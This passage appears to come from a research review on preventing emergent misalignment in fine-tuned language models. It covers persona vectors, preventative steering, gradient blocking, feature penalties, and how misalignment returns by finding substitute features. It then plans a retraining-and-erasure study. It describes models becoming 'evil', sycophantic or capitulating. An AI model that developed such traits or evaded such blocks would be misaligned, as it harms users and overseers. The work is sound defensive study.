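This apparent complete mediation is hard to interpret because the model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training data, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. If the model never learned the narrow lesson, the experiment can't show that the subspace carries the lesson from one topic to others. Nadaf points out that both measures come from the same judge's alignment score, so anything that raises this score will lower the measured bad advice. A harmless fine-tune succeeded fully under the same block, but Nadaf doesn't treat this as independent evidence either.

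The random control is also weaker than it looks, because Nadaf matched the number of directions but not how much of the hidden state they carried.

Removing the subspace only after ordinary training reduced misalignment by 36%, while removing a random subspace didn't reduce it. The subspace seems to have mattered more while the model was learning the behaviour than afterwards. Singh and colleagues found the reverse for Head 3, which could provide most of the finished network's accuracy but wasn't needed to learn the task. However, removing the subspace after training may have been a less effective edit, so the 36% doesn't show that the other 64% depended on other representations.

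### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as being "evil", flattering users or making up facts. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested it further on six traits and four models. There are four steps:

1. Ask a language model questions that invite the trait, once with an instruction to show it and once with an instruction to avoid it.
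2. Have another language model discard the responses that don't fit the instruction.
3. Run the model under study on both sets of responses and average its hidden states over the response tokens at each layer.
4. Subtract one average from the other to get the vector, $v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues also use the vector to screen training data. They project both the training responses and the model's own responses to the same questions onto it, then compare the two. If the training responses lie further along the vector than the model's own, fine-tuning on them should strengthen the trait.

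Even when a prediction succeeds, the data may affect the trait through something that correlates with the vector, rather than through the vector itself. The prediction may also succeed for reasons that aren't specific to the training data. Nadaf used the gradient at the first training step to predict how far fine-tuning would shift the model towards misaligned answers on different questions. The correlations were 0.77 to 0.80, but they mostly reflected that some questions were easier to shift than others, whatever the training data.

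### Adding the trait to prevent it

To limit a trait, Chen, Arditi and colleagues add its persona vector to the hidden states during fine-tuning and take it away afterwards. They call this preventative steering:

$$h' = h + \epsilon v$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the strength. This may seem backwards, but the idea is that if the vector already supplies the trait, the weights have less reason to learn it.

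In the main experiment by Grant and colleagues, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" responses raised its average score for that trait to 91.7 out of 100. With preventative steering, the score was 33.3. Adding a random vector of the same length instead left about 98% of the trait in place. Preventative steering worked less well against making up facts, lowering the score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

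Steering also interfered with harmless learning. When Grant and colleagues rewrote the "evil" training responses in capital letters, the unsteered model learned to write 99.4% of its text in capitals, but the steered model only 50.8%. Stronger steering prevented nearly all of the "evil" trait but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals. A model that fails to learn a trait under strong steering may therefore be learning less from the data in general.

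Preventative steering doesn't hold the representation fixed either. After training, Grant and colleagues removed the vector and measured how far the hidden states had moved along it. They also tested inoculation prompting, which adds prompts asking for the trait during training and omits them afterwards.

| Fine-tuning on "evil" responses | "Evil" score | Movement along the persona vector |
|---|---|---|
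| No defence | 91.7 | +5.7 |
| Preventative steering | 33.3 | −7.0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 31.6 | +2.2 |

The two defences gave similar scores, but the hidden states moved in opposite directions along this vector. The model's position along the vector therefore can't fully explain how strongly it shows the trait. A study that aims to hold a representation fixed needs to measure how the hidden states move, because the two defences look much the same from the final behaviour alone.

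Subtracting the vector during training can make a model more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training every weight of Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32-billion-parameter one. Subtracting random vectors did not increase it. A plausible explanation is that the optimiser compensated by shifting the hidden states back towards the trait, and this shift remained when the researchers stopped subtracting the vector.

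Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction can backfire when the training data are openly harmful. We think this conclusion is too broad, because their experiment subtracted a fixed amount of the direction instead of projecting it out. Training can offset a fixed subtraction by making the component larger, but a projection sets the component to zero whatever the weights are. Nadaf used projection and prevented misalignment from training on openly bad advice, though with LoRA and a different set of directions.

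### Blocking the learning signal

Removing the training signal along a direction may not stop a model from learning the associated trait. Grant and colleagues removed the part of the gradient along the "evil" vector at every layer. After one epoch (one pass through the data), the model scored 89.6 for the trait, compared with 90.0 without the change. When they instead forced this part of the gradient to push against the trait, the score was 0.5.

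Nadaf got a similar result by restricting the gradient of the weights. Misalignment was 26.6% when the weights that write to the hidden state were prevented from changing along the persona subspace, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. This may be because a change in one layer can alter the inputs to later layers, whose existing weights then write more strongly along the blocked directions.

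Neither experiment is therefore evidence that the hidden states' position along the direction is unimportant. Each blocked only the direct learning signal, so the hidden states may still have moved along the direction. (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how sensitive the loss is to concept directions during pretraining, but blocked nothing. They warn that their measure is not evidence that a model uses a concept.)

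### Learning another route

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty instead of a projection. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after it became misaligned, and looked for sparse autoencoder features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. They chose 20 such features at layer 20, then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra term in the loss. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the term is

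$$\lambda \max(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}})^2$$

averaged over the training tokens, where $z_k$ is the feature's activity, $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The model can lower the feature freely, but pays a cost for raising it above its original level. For features that fall with misalignment, the penalty works the other way round.

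The penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of harmful training data. Performance on the training task fell by a relative 4%, and incoherent answers became 2.7 percentage points more common. Penalising random features, or those that changed most during fine-tuning, had less effect or none. Penalising the same 20 features reduced misalignment on all six datasets, although the features were chosen using only examples of bad financial advice.

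But misalignment gradually returned with more epochs of training, even under a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations: later layers had learned to bypass the block, other features at layer 20 had replaced the penalised ones, or the meaning of the penalised features had changed.

Freezing every layer after layer 20 did not stop misalignment from returning, so changes in those layers weren't necessary. Replacing the model's hidden states at layer 20 with the original model's as each token was generated eliminated the misalignment. The signal must therefore have reached layer 20, though replacing the whole state can't show which features carried it. The best evidence that other features substituted for the penalized ones is that a new search found more features at that layer that could control misalignment. Adding them to the penalty kept misalignment lower during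 extended training.

If the behaviour returns despite the block, the blocked features aren't strictly necessary for the data to produce it. They could still have produced most of the effect in an ordinary run, because training doesn't push a model to form a substitute when the original features are available. Editing those features in the model trained without the penalty as well would help estimate what they normally do.

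### Slower learning

A block can also appear to work because it slows learning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) examined checkpoints saved during fine-tuning and found that broad misalignment appears late, after the model has nearly mastered the narrow task. Anything that slows learning might therefore keep a model from reaching the point where misalignment starts.

One result in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* may be an example. The researchers blocked weight updates along a direction that distinguished misaligned from aligned answers. After one epoch, 0.6% of answers were misaligned and the model wrote insecure code 78.8% of the time. After two epochs, these figures were 3.3% and 93.6%, close to the unrestricted model's 4.0% and 93.9%. The researchers say the model found new directions for the persona. But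 after one epoch the model had also learned much less of the task, so slower learning could explain at least part of the low misalignment rate at that point.

The paper's own method, GRASP, is harder to explain this way. It first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the largest component of the change in each weight matrix. It then fine-tunes the original model again with that component blocked. After three epochs, the model wrote insecure code 92.3% of the time and gave no misaligned answers. Like Nadaf's unsuccessful block, GRASP restricts weight updates, but it chooses which directions to block from the weight changes in the first run rather than from hidden states. This probably made it better at blocking the changes that fine-tuning normally makes.

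It is therefore fairer to compare models with similar task performance than models with the same number of training steps. Another useful check, from *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), is to train with each defence on harmless data and see whether the model still learns.

### Directions that move

Most of these blocks use a direction estimated before the training run they are meant to control. If the model changes how it represents the property during training, the block will act on the wrong direction. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found this kind of drift in the direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. Re-estimating the direction during training could correct for this, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that refusal directions re-estimated during fine-tuning were very unstable, and uses a fixed one instead.

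Representations don't always drift during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors from very early in pretraining could still steer the finished, instruction-tuned model, although their effect varied between traits.

For *BLOCK-EM*, the question remains open. Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider drift unlikely, partly because the autoencoder could still reconstruct the hidden states accurately after extended training. But in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), hidden states before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity above 0.96 (1 means identical directions), while the similarity of their autoencoder features fell as low as 0.557. This shows that features can change a great deal while the hidden states look stable, though it doesn't prove that the features changed their meaning.

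The right direction can also depend on the training data. Soligo and colleagues had found that models misaligned by different datasets had very similar misalignment directions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) confirmed this for advice and general chat data, but found little similarity between those directions and the ones from code. The high similarity (0.90) that Nadaf found between three models fits this pattern, because all three had trained on bad advice.

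Removing the misalignment direction of a model trained on bad medical advice made that model less misaligned, but removing the same direction from a model trained on insecure code made it more misaligned. When a block fails on a new dataset, it may have targeted the wrong direction for that dataset, so researchers should estimate the direction again on the new data before concluding that the representation doesn't mediate the effect.

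## Designing a combined study

Retraining on changed data and editing a trained model answer different questions. To answer both, a study can train a model on each version of the data and then test every model under each kind of edit. Suppose we suspect that a model chooses verb forms using a representation of subject number, and that it learned this representation from sentences with another noun between the subject and a verb that shows number, such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". In these sentences, copying the number of the nearest noun doesn't always work.

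### Nine conditions

The study needs three training corpora:

- **Natural:** the original text.
- **Number cues removed:** in the suspect sentences, the verb changes to a form that doesn't show number, so "locks" and "lock" both become "locked".
- **Unrelated edits:** equally many other sentences get a change that has nothing to do with number, such as "locked" to "had locked".

The sentences for the unrelated edits should resemble the suspect ones. For each sentence they removed, Dai and colleagues found the ten remaining sentences of the same length with the closest average word frequency and picked one at random as its match.

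Every model then takes the same test, on new sentences with a noun between the subject and the verb, under three run-time conditions: no edit, number erased, and a random subspace of the same size erased. Here are some invented accuracies:

| Training corpus | No edit | Number erased | Random subspace erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 94% | 71% | 92% |
| Number cues removed | 80% | 76% | 78% |
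| Unrelated edits | 93% | 70% | 91% |

Erasing a random subspace costs 2 points in every model, which is general damage. The erasure-specific cost is the further loss from erasing number:

- Natural: $92 - 71 = 21$ points
- Number cues removed: $78 - 76 = 2$ points
- Unrelated edits: $91 - 70 = 21$ points

The data effect is the $93 - 80 = 13$ point difference between the model trained on unrelated edits and the one trained without number cues. The model trained on unrelated edits is the baseline because changing the text at all lowered performance by 1 point. The interaction is $21 - 2 = 19$ points, which shows that a model trained without the cues relies much less on the erased subspace.

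The data effect is smaller than the erasure cost because retraining lets a model find other cues. If the nearest noun has the same number as the subject in 80% of the test sentences, a model that always copies the nearest noun will score 80%. A trained model that loses its number information at run time has no chance to learn this. With number erased, the model trained without the cues does 6 points better than the one trained on unrelated edits (76% and 70%). That advantage accounts for the difference, as the last two columns show:

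$$\underbrace{91 - 78}_{13} = \underbrace{(91 - 70)}_{21} - \underbrace{(78 - 76)}_{2} - \underbrace{(76 - 70)}_{6}$$

To check this explanation, we can split the test sentences by whether the two nouns have the same number. A model that copies the number of the nearest noun will get all the sentences with matching nouns right and all the others wrong.

An interaction can also arise because one model's accuracy is already close to chance. If removing the cues had left accuracy at 55%, erasure could have lowered it by only about 5 points, to chance. At 80% this isn't a problem, but the calculation is still worth repeating with answer margins. The interaction also differs from the mediated effect defined earlier, because erasure removes the information from both models, whereas measuring a mediated effect requires giving one model the other's representation.

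### How real studies compare

The experiment by Dai and colleagues is the closest real example of the data half of the design. Their models averaged 90.1% accuracy on one test, which used sentences like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". Accuracy was still 90.1% after they removed 60,000 random sentences and retrained, but it fell to 80.4% when they instead removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that didn't contain this construction. Removing 60,000 sentences that did contain it left accuracy at 90.0%. These were only about 13% of the sentences with the construction, so the rest may have been enough to learn from. A combined study should therefore edit all the suspect sentences.

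In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on clean web text, with or without added posts from the forum 4chan. They then steered each model away from toxic language at run time, using several steering strengths. On a toxicity score from 0 to 100, strong steering lowered the clean model's score by 21.6 points, from 41.4 to 19.8. It lowered the score of the model trained with 10% toxic data by 46.9 points, from 49.5 to 2.6. The difference between these two effects, 25.3 points, is the interaction between training data and steering. Probes for toxicity were also slightly more accurate on a model trained with 25% toxic data than on the clean one.

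Some of this interaction may be general damage, because strong steering also raised prediction loss more in the toxic-data model (from 2.62 to 3.23) than in the clean model (from 2.60 to 2.88). But damage can't explain all of it, because with weak steering the toxic-data model scored 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, better on both measures than the clean model under strong steering. The design lacked an equivalent of our unrelated edits, such as a model trained with the same amount of extra text from a harmless forum. Without one, we can't tell whether the toxicity of the posts mattered or just the extra informal text.

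### A new probe for every model

Each retrained model needs its own probe and its own erased subspace, because the same information may lie in different directions. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), probes fell to near chance after their model had trained for another 1,500 steps, and did no better than chance when moved between models trained from different random seeds. A linear map between the old and new hidden states, fitted without labels, restored the probe's performance in all nine cases, so the information was still there after the extra training.

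If we used the natural model's probe on the model trained without number cues, a low score could mean that the representation was missing or only that it had moved. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, reused one probe across public checkpoints and also fitted a new probe at each checkpoint. During post-training (the fine-tuning that follows pretraining), the reused probe's accuracy changed differently from that of the new probes, so its score alone would not have shown how readable the information still was.

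Probes trained on a base model sometimes still work after post-training. In *Represented but misread* (2026), the performance of such probes changed little after post-training when they were applied to the tokens of a text. At the final position, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained on the post-trained models performed worse in four of six model families. It is hard to know in advance which positions will be stable, so it is safer to fit new probes at every position.

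The amount of probe training data should also be the same for every model. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image classifiers from identical starting weights on two tasks in opposite orders, then on the same final data. The two networks in a pair usually reached almost the same accuracy but had different hidden states. With 50 labelled examples per class, new probes were 0.6 points more accurate for one training order than for the other. With 500, the difference was 0.1 points. A small probing dataset could make a representation seem weaker when the probe just needs more examples to learn to read it.

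The study should use the same rule to choose the erased subspace in every model, such as removing directions until a new probe scores within 2 points of chance. This rule may remove almost nothing from the model trained without the cues if a probe can barely decode number there, so it helps to repeat the test with equally many directions erased from every model. In both tests, each model's random subspace should match its number subspace in size and variance.

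### Training runs as the unit of replication

If a model scores 80% on 10,000 test sentences, the standard error of its accuracy is only 0.4 points. That doesn't include how much the accuracy would vary if we trained the model again. Test sentences are the right unit of replication for a claim about one released model, but our claim is about the effect of the training data, so we need several training runs for each corpus.

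Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 25 times for *The MultiBERTs*, each time with a different random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. In a test of gender bias, the correlation between the model's errors and the share of women in each occupation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, depending largely on the seed.

For each seed, the three models should start from the same weights and see the data in the same order. We then calculate one interaction per seed. Suppose the interactions for five seeds are 15, 22, 18, 21 and 19 points. The mean is 19, the standard deviation is 2.7 and the standard error is $2.7/\sqrt{5} \approx 1.2$. With so few seeds, the 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus 2.78 standard errors, or about 15.6 to 22.4.

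Five seeds is close to the minimum. Dai and colleagues used a sign-flip test, which assumes that if the edit made no difference, each seed's result was equally likely to be positive or negative. Five seeds give $2^5 = 32$ combinations of signs, so the smallest possible one-sided $p$-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. With four seeds it would be 1/16, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Their seeds varied only the starting weights, so the test doesn't account for differences caused by the order of the data.

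The test sentences are a sample too. Sellam and colleagues account for both sources of error with the Multi-Bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random sets of seeds and test items, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. In one of their comparisons, this gave $p = 0.132$. Resampling only the seeds gave 0.005, which someone who ignored the test items would have reported as a clear effect. Resampling only the test items gave 0.053.

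Repeating the probe or the random erasure doesn't increase the number of independently trained models, so we should average the repeats within each model, as Mutlu did with five probe seeds for each of 20 pairs of networks. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which removed random sets of attention heads as a control, recommends at least five random draws if the control has a large or unexpected effect, and accepts one if the effect is small.

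Some training runs may also go wrong. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained Pythia models from ten seeds at each of five sizes. Two of the ten models at the largest size had spikes in their training loss and were outliers in accuracy. A rule for excluding such runs should use the training loss, not agreement accuracy, and should drop all three models that share the seed.

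### Choices to make in advance

Preregistration means publishing a time-stamped plan of the hypotheses, methods and analysis before running the study. It is especially useful for a combined study, because testing many layers, edits and checkpoints gives researchers many chances to pick a favourable result. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) found only four papers in the main archive of language-processing research that mentioned preregistration.

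A search over hundreds of locations in a model can produce a respectable score from noise. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for attention heads that predict whether a model will abandon a correct answer when a user objects. In a model with half a billion parameters, the best of 336 heads scored 0.742, where 0.5 is chance. When they shuffled the labels, the best head scored at least that high in about one shuffle in 20.

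For our study, we would train one extra seed as a pilot, use it to settle the details and leave it out of the final analysis. The plan should then fix:

- **The layer and position.** We could choose the layer where the edit is most complete and selective on validation sentences. Ravulapalli and Chadha discarded one of their earlier results because it had used test accuracy to choose the layer.
- **The edit strength.** This should also depend on completeness and selectivity, not on how much accuracy falls.
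- **The length of training.** Dai and colleagues tested each retrained model at the epoch where the corresponding full-corpus model had its lowest validation loss. Using each model's own best epoch, or the last one, gave nearly the same results.
- **The number of seeds.** Adding seeds until the result becomes significant makes false positives more likely.
- **The smallest effect that matters.** We use 3 points below.
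- **The numerical precision.** When Aamir and Bin Adil switched from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, more than one in ten of their labels for the model's responses changed. All nine conditions should use the same precision.

A common objection to preregistration is that researchers learn a lot by looking at their data, so they can't state their best hypotheses beforehand. Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept this, and suggest labelling such findings as exploratory and confirming them on new data. In our study, new seeds would serve this purpose. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) covers the more controversial question of whether the field should require preregistration.

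A spending limit is a legitimate stopping rule if it doesn't depend on the results, but the plan should say which runs to drop first. Aamir and Bin Adil's plan required testing an edit on their 14-billion-parameter model, but they postponed the test when they reached their limit. They reported this openly, but they had only three models to support their claim that better probes find directions with more effect on behaviour.

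### From results to conclusions

In this table, "none" means the confidence interval lies entirely within 3 points of zero. The control model is the one trained on unrelated edits.

| Data effect | Erasure-specific cost, control model | Erasure-specific cost, cues removed | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Large | Small | The cues made the model rely more on the erased subspace. |
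| None | Large | Small | The cues changed how the model chooses verbs, but it can do as well without them. |
| Yes | Large | Equally large | The model relies on the subspace either way. The cues may improve accuracy by another route. |
| None | Large | Equally large | The model relies on the subspace but doesn't need these cues to learn to use it. |
| Yes | None | None | The cues matter, but there is no evidence that they act through this subspace. |
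| None | None | None | On this test, neither the cues nor the subspace matters by more than 3 points. |
| Any | Unclear: wide intervals, or a new probe still reads number after erasure | Unclear | No conclusion about whether the model relies on number. |

Our invented results fit the first row. As with the swapped pronouns, new probes can then help show whether the cues led the model to form the representation or mainly trained later layers to use it.

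A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that there was no effect. When Aamir and Bin Adil erased their direction from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it abandoned correct answers 4.8 percentage points less often. They report no effect in two other models. For Llama 8B, the change was +1.4 points with a 95% interval from −2.0 to +4.8, which rules out a reduction of 4.8 points. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the change was −2.1 points with an interval from −5.9 to +2.1. This interval includes −4.8, so the smaller Qwen model might have responded as strongly as the larger one.

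In an equivalence test, an effect counts as "none" if its 90% interval fits inside the chosen margin. (The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level.) Mutlu compared probes with 500 examples per class using a margin of 0.5 points. The interval ran from −0.04 to 0.22, so the probes were equivalent by that standard. In our study, five seeds with a standard deviation of 2.7 give an interval of about 2.6 points either side of the mean, so the mean would have to be within 0.4 points of zero to pass. With ten seeds, it could be up to 1.4 points away. Showing that an effect is absent can therefore take more training runs than detecting a large one.

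A null result also needs a positive control, an edit at the same location that should change the model's output. Ravulapalli and Chadha corrected 56 of a partly trained Pythia model's 298 mistakes by steering it towards the answer that a probe read from its hidden state. Steering it towards the true answer with the same method corrected 239, so the weaker result can't be explained by the location being insensitive to edits. In our study, copying the whole hidden state from a matched sentence would be a suitable control.

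To check the probes and edits themselves, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends applying the same method to networks with random weights, or to shuffled labels. If $B$ such runs produce $k$ results at least as strong as the real one, the $p$-value is

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}$$

If none of 99 runs gives a result as strong, $p = 0.01$. The same formula works for comparing the drop in performance from erasing number with the drops from erasing many random subspaces.

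### Cheaper versions

Training takes most of the compute, far more than fitting probes and editing hidden states. The models used by Dai and colleagues had 67 million parameters, and a typical run took 23 hours on one H100 GPU. Training on three corpora with five seeds each would require 15 runs, or about 345 GPU-hours. The 1-billion-parameter models of Li and colleagues took up to 192 GPU-hours each, so 15 of them could take almost 2,900.

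Starting from an existing checkpoint saves most of the training. Sellam and colleagues tried to reduce gender bias by swapping pronouns in BERT's training text. Continuing to train the finished models on the new text for 50,000 steps lowered the average bias correlation from 0.42 to 0.26. Training new models on that text for 2 million steps gave 0.19, so continued training achieved about 70% of the reduction with one-fortieth of the steps. But continued training shows only how new data change an existing representation, not whether the original data were needed to form it.

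An earlier checkpoint is better for that question. In the models trained by van der Wal and colleagues, most of the linguistic properties that probes could read became much easier to read between about step 1,000 and step 10,000 of 143,000. If subject number follows the same course, we could restart near step 1,000 and train to step 10,000, using about 6% of the steps in a full run. A pilot probe would show whether number was already readable at the starting checkpoint.

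Small models are another option, although their results may not carry over to larger ones. The smallest Pythia models also get worse at some tasks late in training, so the final checkpoint isn't always the best one to study.

Researchers who can't train language models can use the ones Jumelet describes, which were trained on filtered versions of Wikipedia and are available online with their code and data. One filter removes the 18.5% of sentences in which a phrase such as "of lights" comes between the subject and the verb. The filtered corpora all have the same number of lines, so a model trained with an unrelated construction removed can stand in for our unrelated edits. Applying the three run-time conditions to these models would give a version of the full design without new pretraining.

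The 25 BERT models and the 50 Pythia runs can fill only the top row of our table, because they vary the seed but not the content of the training data. Researchers can use them to measure how much the performance drop from erasing number varies between seeds, and then decide how many training runs a full study would need.
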